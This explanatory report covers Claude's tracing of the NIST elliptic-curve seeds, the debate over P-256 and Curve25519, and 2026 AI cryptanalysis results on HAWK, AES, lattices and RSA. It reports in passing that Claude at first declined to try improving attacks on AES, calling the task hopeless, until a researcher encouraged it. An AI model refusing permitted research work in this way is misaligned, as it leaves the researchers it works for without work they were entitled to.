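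Robinson thanked them all on ISRG's behalf on 29 October, writing that "the answer itself strengthens confidence in cryptography that secures much of the web". Robinson also wrote that doubt of the kind that surrounded the seeds "chips away at trust". ISRG is not a neutral judge, since it had just received the prize and Let's Encrypt issues certificates for keys on P-256 and P-384. But Robinson only called the answer reassuring and did not claim that it proves the curves secure.

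### "Most researchers trusted the curves already"

Anthropic presented the finding as a "fun closing chapter" and wrote that most researchers had already trusted the curves. Valsorda agrees that practitioners had no serious concerns. He thinks the suspicion appealed mainly to "the non-specialist public" and damaged confidence in sound cryptography, which is partly why he offered the bounty.

This plays down how many specialists had doubts. Schneier, Bernstein, Lange and the designers of the Brainpool curves had all publicly objected to the unexplained seeds. Cook, a mathematician who considers the curves exonerated, writes that suspicion had held back their adoption. P-256 still became one of the most widely used curves on the web, but newer software often chose a different curve. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, lists Chrome, Firefox,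 Signal, WhatsApp and WireGuard among the products where 256-bit curves, Curve25519 in particular, were the default for a long time. It is hard to say how much of that was due to distrust of the NSA, because Curve25519 was also fast and easier to program safely.

The podcaster Steve Gibson told listeners of *Security Now* that the finding was strong reassurance that the curves were not deliberately weakened, according to TWiT.tv's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), an AI-generated, human-reviewed summary of the episode. The summary also calls the NSA's methods "routine, transparent"; they were routine, but nobody outside the agency could see them for 26 years.

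### Valsorda's case for the NIST curves

Valsorda wrote in October that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519 and the two schemes built on it, Ed25519 for signatures and X25519 for agreeing on keys. In his view, the seeds were the last of four problems whose solutions complete the "rehabilitation arc" of the NIST curves. The other three concern how easily a programmer can make a mistake.

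One of them is the secret number k that a signer picks afresh for every ECDSA signature. If a faulty random number generator supplies the same k twice, anyone can compute the private key. Take the toy curve with 29 points, the private key d = 14 and k = 5. Since 5G = (7, 20), the first half of every signature made with this k is r = 7. For two messages whose hashes are 3 and 10, the formula s = (e + dr)/k gives s = 26 and s = 10 modulo 29. An eavesdropper who sees both signatures can subtract one equation from the other to get

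k = (3 − 10)/(26 − 10) = 5 (mod 29),

and then

d = (26 × 5 − 3)/7 = 14 (mod 29).

Deterministic signing computes k from the private key and the message, so two different messages practically never share a k and the signer needs no random numbers. Hedged signing also mixes in fresh random numbers. If those are bad, k still depends on the message and the key.

Adding points can also go wrong. The textbook method uses the slope of the line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). When the two points are the same, this is 0/0, and the program has to switch to another formula. Opposite points and the point at infinity also need exceptions. A program that omits one gives wrong answers on rare inputs. Even a program that handles them all may take a different amount of time for each case, and an attacker who measures those times can learn something about the private key. In 2015 Renes, Costello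 and Batina published complete addition formulas for curves like NIST's, which handle every pair of points the same way.

The remaining improvement is to the underlying arithmetic modulo p. Because 256-bit numbers don't fit into a computer's registers, programs split them up and carry digits from one part to the next. A mistake in the carrying may show up so rarely that ordinary testing misses it. Programmers can now use code from projects such as MIT's fiat-crypto, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the arithmetic is correct.

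These are good reasons to stop avoiding the NIST curves, but not to prefer them. Ed25519 had deterministic signing and complete formulas from the start, and fiat-crypto covers the arithmetic of Curve25519 too. Valsorda's post leaves out a stronger argument, which is that the P-curves have a prime number of points. The number of points on Curve25519 is eight times a prime, and the extra factor of eight has caused bugs in more complicated protocols.

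### Replies from the other side

A reader commenting on ant1's Russian news item *Claude выяснил, откуда взялись параметры эллиптических кривых NIST* (2026) claimed that Valsorda had no technical reasons for his recommendation and only wanted to spite Bernstein. The first claim is wrong, since most of Valsorda's reasons are technical, and the reader gave no evidence for the second.

Another commenter wrote that one cannot trust state agencies to design ciphers but can trust Bernstein, citing his other work, including the widely used cipher ChaCha20. Many people probably choose their cryptography this way, but this argument differs from the one for rigidity, which is supposed to make trust in the designer unnecessary.

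Bernstein and Lange do not appear to have replied in public. Two of their earlier objections don't depend on where the seeds came from. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), a revised version of comments they had sent to NIST, cites press reports of an NSA programme that spent $250 million a year, partly to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and to influence standards. The paper also points out that people use the curves in the signature standard for other purposes, including agreeing on encryption keys. A weak curve would therefore let an eavesdropper read messages as well as forge them.

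Claude's findings should, however, change how the SafeCurves website rates the NIST curves, which it calls "manipulatable". Their designers had about 30 bits of freedom, roughly as much as the designers of the Brainpool curves, so the two sets belong at the same level, one above the NIST curves' current rating. Curve25519 would still rank above both, so someone who cares most about rigidity can accept Claude's findings and still prefer Curve25519.

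In a comment on Schneier's 2023 post about the bounty, Izac Hampton agreed with Bernstein and Lange that even an innocent-looking sentence would not clear the NSA. But Hampton also recalled that DES, an older American cipher, contained unexplained numbers too, and that almost 20 years passed before the public learned that they protected it against an attack.

### Bitcoin's other curve

Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, chose a curve called secp256k1 rather than P-256. Its equation is y² = x³ + 7, over a different 256-bit prime from P-256. It has no seed, and its coefficients are about as simple as they could be. Both curves appear in the same industry list, where P-256 is called secp256r1.

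Many Bitcoin users like to think that Nakamoto saw through the NSA. When the news came out, Nicolas Bacca, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, posted "Checkmate Satoshi" on X, and later said it was a joke. Pete Kim, who leads Coinbase's wallet, suggested that fear of an NSA backdoor had strongly influenced the choice of secp256k1 for Bitcoin and Ethereum, and that Claude's result weakened this suspicion. EconoTimes' *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026) collected these posts and noted that the finding doesn't establish why Nakamoto chose secp256k1.

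Kim's theory is possible, because Scott had raised the suspicion in 1999, ten years before Bitcoin started. But Nakamoto gave a more mundane explanation in an email that Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, later published. Nakamoto said he had found no recommendation for a type of curve and had simply picked one. The finding gives Bitcoin users no reason to think better or worse of secp256k1, because it concerns P-256's seed and secp256k1 has no seed.

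Ethereum developers had a more direct interest in the answer. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* mentions EIP-7212, a proposal to build P-256 signature verification into Ethereum. The security chips in many phones sign with P-256 and cannot use secp256k1, so the change would let people approve payments with the phones they already have. If P-256 had a backdoor, anyone who knew how to use it could have taken their money.

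### NIST, the NSA and the remaining distrust

Neither NIST nor the NSA appears to have commented publicly on the solved seeds. Nobody needs them to confirm the recipe, but probably only the NSA could explain the skipped candidates and the seed of B-163, if it still has the program.

EconoTimes reports that Adam Back, head of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, criticised the NSA for never disclosing a reproducible method. The criticism still applies after the finding, because one line in the standard naming the generator and the start times would have let any reader reproduce the seeds in 2000. The NSA may have kept quiet because it saw nothing worth explaining, but users of the curves had no way to know that.

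Schneier wrote in 2013 that he no longer trusted the constants, and he does not seem to have said whether he trusts them now. In December he wrote about the NSA's call for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) said the call surprised him because the new algorithms are all relatively young.

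Wang has a newer suspicion, unrelated to the seeds, that by 2015 the NSA knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves. That year the agency replaced Suite B with a list that dropped P-256 and kept P-384, but allowed RSA, an older system, at about the strength P-256 was supposed to have. It also advised suppliers who had not yet switched to elliptic curves not to spend much on switching. The agency cited progress in quantum computing, which Wang finds unconvincing because a quantum computer would break RSA as well. According to Wang, Menezes also suspects that the NSA knew of such an attack.

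The evidence is circumstantial, and an agency planning for quantum computers could have had other reasons to spare its suppliers two costly changes in a row. If Wang is right, the NSA had found a weakness in curves of this size and kept it secret. That would not mean it had rigged P-256, because the theory also covers Curve25519, which the NSA had no part in choosing.

### Advice to users

In October, Anthropic advised doing nothing. Valsorda joked that the NIST curves had recovered their reputation "just in time" for post-quantum signatures to replace them. A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem on any of these curves, even one with a well-documented seed.

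Less than seven weeks after recommending the NIST curves, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, on 2 December, that P-256 and Curve25519 were both "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from the wording of the advisory, in which the NSA told organisations to look for uses of elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and of the family of signatures that includes Ed25519. The advisory followed new discoveries by AI companies, and it still accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary solutions. The absence of P-256 alone would prove little, because the NSA had dropped it from its approved list in 2015.

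He now advises people to move to post-quantum methods as fast as they can, and to use P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys for signatures only where that isn't yet possible. He no longer recommends relying on either P-256 or Curve25519, which makes the October debate largely irrelevant to anyone choosing between them.

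## What the result says about AI in cryptographic research

Claude found out where the seeds came from. It did not find a weakness in ECDSA or prove anything about its security.

Working out how somebody made a number is forensic work. An answer must exist because somebody made the number, and the search ends when a guess reproduces it exactly. Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses that an algorithm may not have, so repeated failure can mean that the algorithm is strong or that everyone has missed something. A proof shows that a statement holds in every case, for example that anyone who could break a certain system could also solve a well-known hard problem.

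The seed case involved a little cryptanalysis, since Claude recovered the hidden state of lrand48 from its output. But lrand48 was never designed to be secure, and Human Coders News mentions only established tools in its account of the search. The new idea was to treat the seeds as output from this generator.

### Why the seeds are a good test

Judging an AI model's research usually takes an expert, and experts can disagree. Here, anyone can check a proposed answer by testing whether it reproduces all 160 bits of a seed.

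Claude also can't have remembered the answer, because nobody had published it. In most tests of AI in cryptography, memorization is hard to rule out. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a collection of ciphers for measuring how well language models attack them, includes a case study of the signature scheme AIMer. Researchers published an attack on its core in May 2026, after the training data of the tested models ended, so the models presumably had to work out their own. Some succeeded, all with a more elementary method than the published one. Success also depended on ordinary programming. Models that wrote their own compact solver succeeded, while those that gave the same equations to general-purpose mathematics software ran out of memory or time.

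Other people's failures are harder to interpret. Weis, the password crackers and Anthropic's own employees had nearly all been looking for a sentence. Their failures show that the problem was hard for people who believed the story about the joke, but are much weaker evidence of how hard it was for someone who didn't.

Claude's willingness to leave that story aside is therefore the most interesting part of the result and the part that depends most on how the employee asked the question.

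### What Anthropic's report leaves open

Valsorda's program confirms the recipe but not how Claude found it. The only account of the search is a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits when the model looks capable. Outsiders can't repeat the search with the same model, because Anthropic used an internal research version.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the number of attempts. The half hour could be the length of Claude's only run or of the best of many. Even a hundred runs of that length would have taken only 50 hours, so a large number wouldn't make the discovery less impressive. It would, however, lower the success rate one should expect from such a model, as would failed attempts at other old puzzles, if Anthropic made any.

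The prompt may have helped by leaving out the joke about a pay rise. If the employee had begun with it, Claude might have responded with a list of sentences to hash. An earlier Anthropic project gives some reason to think the omission helped. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that when a researcher asked Claude in 2026 to improve on the best attacks against AES, the world's most widely used cipher, Claude at first declined to try, objecting that this was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". So Claude can be put off by what everyone in a field believes.

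Somebody could test this by asking a model the same question with and without the story. The model's training data would have to end before 16 October 2026, because later data may include the answer.

### Was it brute force?

Cook is less impressed. In a footnote to his post about the finding, he writes that the search "required a lot of brute force". He grants that thinking of possibilities to check took some cleverness, but calls even that a sort of brute force "at a higher level of abstraction". He concludes that the result doesn't necessarily make language models a threat to encryption.

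Computing power was enough to solve the problem. Once somebody suspects lrand48, a processor that tests a billion states a second needs 18 minutes to try every state that fits the first byte of a P-curve seed, without LLL.

But this counts against Cook's description. If the right search takes 18 minutes on one processor, a lack of computing power can't have held people up for 26 years. The password crackers Valsorda had called on had plenty of computing power but were working from the wrong hypothesis.

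A purer example of what Cook has in mind came six weeks later. In late November, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by using two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess every plausible wording, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The bounty had called for this kind of search, and it worked here because the hash did come from a sentence.

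Cook has a better point about hypotheses. The C library has only a few random number generators, and a patient person could have listed and tested them all, so Claude's guess took no deep insight. But much research consists of making such lists, and the hard part is including the right answer, which for years nobody who published on the seeds had done.

Cook is also right that tracing a seed is different from breaking a cipher. Other results from 2026 bear on whether AI models can break ciphers.

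### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

On 28 July 2026, eleven weeks before the seed result, Anthropic published two pieces of cryptanalysis by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One concerned HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. It was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine third-round candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026).

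Claude found an attack on HAWK that cuts its effective key length roughly in half. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the work needed to recover a key fell from an estimated 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Anthropic's program carries out this attack in a few hours. But HAWK-256 is only a practice target, and attacks on the sizes meant for real use remain impractical. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product needed to change.

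HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced the scheme's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that they confirmed the finding and withdrew from the competition.

The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of Claude worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. Of the two that looked at the decisive idea, one dismissed it too early and the other found a way to use it. After exchanging messages, they agreed that it worked. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

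The other result is an attack on a weakened form of AES. Claude attacked seven rounds of a version that normally scrambles its input in ten. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. Anthropic estimates that Claude's attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still far from practical. An attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is more data than all the world's computers could hold.

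This project also cost about $100,000. Claude had more freedom than with HAWK, but it needed encouragement. The researcher told it that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve", and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages. These contained no cryptography; in them, the researcher essentially told Claude not to settle for easy problems or switch to another cipher.

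In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matt Green, one of the bounty's backers, considers the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He calls the AES attack a small increment and doubts that anyone can tell how real the speedup is, since nobody can run an attack that takes 2⁸⁹ operations.

Green also notes that the HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. It applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which he thinks AI models are especially good at. The same is true of the seed case. The criticism that these results use only known techniques is weaker than it sounds, because such techniques were enough to remove HAWK, a serious candidate, from a NIST competition.

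### Checking the answers

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that cryptanalysis is "uniquely suited to autonomous intelligence" because a recovered key or a forged signature can be checked immediately and exactly. The paper adds that language models on their own still stall on harder problems, and need software that connects them to solvers and large computers and keeps reproducible records.

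That describes the seeds and HAWK well, but not the attack on AES. Claude took a week to develop the AES attack, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic estimates that the human work, including writing the paper, took several hundred hours, though it notes that these researchers were not experts in cryptography. Models have given Green surprising answers to his own research questions. He warns that they are much better at producing plausible results than real ones.

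The company has since preferred attacks that people can run, or at least has trusted them more. One of these recovers the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer when the cipher is reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed about 2⁸⁶ steps. Anyone can pick a random key and see whether the program finds it, which is nearly as good a test as regenerating a seed.

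### The lattice papers

Anthropic's papers of 30 November concern lattices, the slanted grids that Claude used to recover the generator's state. Those grids had at most 20 dimensions, so finding short steps through them was easy. Nobody knows a practical way to do this in many hundreds of dimensions, and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on that difficulty. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards faster.

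One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the size n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while the exponential 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If an attack's running time grows this slowly, increasing n adds much less security than designers had assumed.

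None of this breaks the standards. Anthropic showed the work in advance to outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the new algorithm would take vastly more computation to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA than already known attacks, and called its scale "galactic". The algorithm would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

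In the post that Tsai quotes, Aaronson also points out that the computation required still grows exponentially with another measure of the lattice, its rank. He says the importance of the result may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that. The panel expects improvements soon. Anthropic told Reuters that the algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

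The other papers help defenders by strengthening the theoretical case for cryptography based on lattices without the extra structure, which the panel counts as meaningful evidence for its security. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in the Lean language. Lean verifies each step of a proof, which removes much of the work that held up the AES result. People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means.

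### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

RSA, the older system that elliptic curves were supposed to replace, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on RSA with 1024-bit numbers, a size that NIST no longer allows for making new signatures. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

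In the first paper, two AI agents repeated an attack that another group had carried out in September. The attack forges a signature without finding the private key. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the agents reduced the computing time from 1,380 years on one processor core to 391. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments, and fixed their mistakes without a person debugging the program.

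The agents took less than four days, compared with five months for the September group. Most of that difference comes from Google's hardware, since the agents could use up to 300,000 cores at once. The 3.5-fold fall in cost is a fairer measure of the agents' contribution, and it came mainly from better code and organisation. The attack is hard to use in practice because the signing service would have to answer about four billion requests from the attacker. DeepMind tested it on a software imitation of such a service.

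The second paper proposes a way to factor many 1024-bit keys with less computation. Preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key does now, and each key after that would take about a thirtieth as much, so breaking thirty keys would take roughly as much as breaking two does today. These figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the method.

### The restricted findings of December

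In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. The question became urgent within five months. Tests of unreleased models had turned up the weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but they have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

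The government's statements of 2 December are hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares the two. Both can be true if an attack is expensive or will take time to become practical, but neither notice explains this.

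Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some assumptions or break a system completely. He still takes the joint statement as a sign that AI is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. But the statement rules out only an immediate threat to the public, so there could still be a serious attack that few people could afford to run or that only the two companies know about.

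Unlike the seed result, these findings may matter to everyone who uses the internet but can't be checked by outsiders, who also can't learn how much of the work the models did. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, did confirm that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The two companies also say they found the weaknesses separately. That would be stronger evidence if neither knew of the other's success, because knowing that a weakness exists makes it much easier to find.

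### Beyond the seeds

The HAWK result shows that a model can find a weakness that nobody knew existed, which the work on the seeds could not show. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The attack on AES is a small advance on a problem where people had used up the easy ideas, and a model produced it with almost no technical help from a person.

In the lattice papers, a model produced general theorems, some of which give people better reasons to trust a system. Tracing the seeds also increased trust in the NIST curves, but only by removing a suspicion about how the NSA chose them. DeepMind's agents did engineering on a larger scale than the seed search required, because they had to keep a calculation running across hundreds of thousands of processor cores.

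Of these findings, only those from December have led a government to urge organisations to replace cryptography they use today. The seed result posed no such risk, so Anthropic could publish the complete recipe within two days of claiming the prize.
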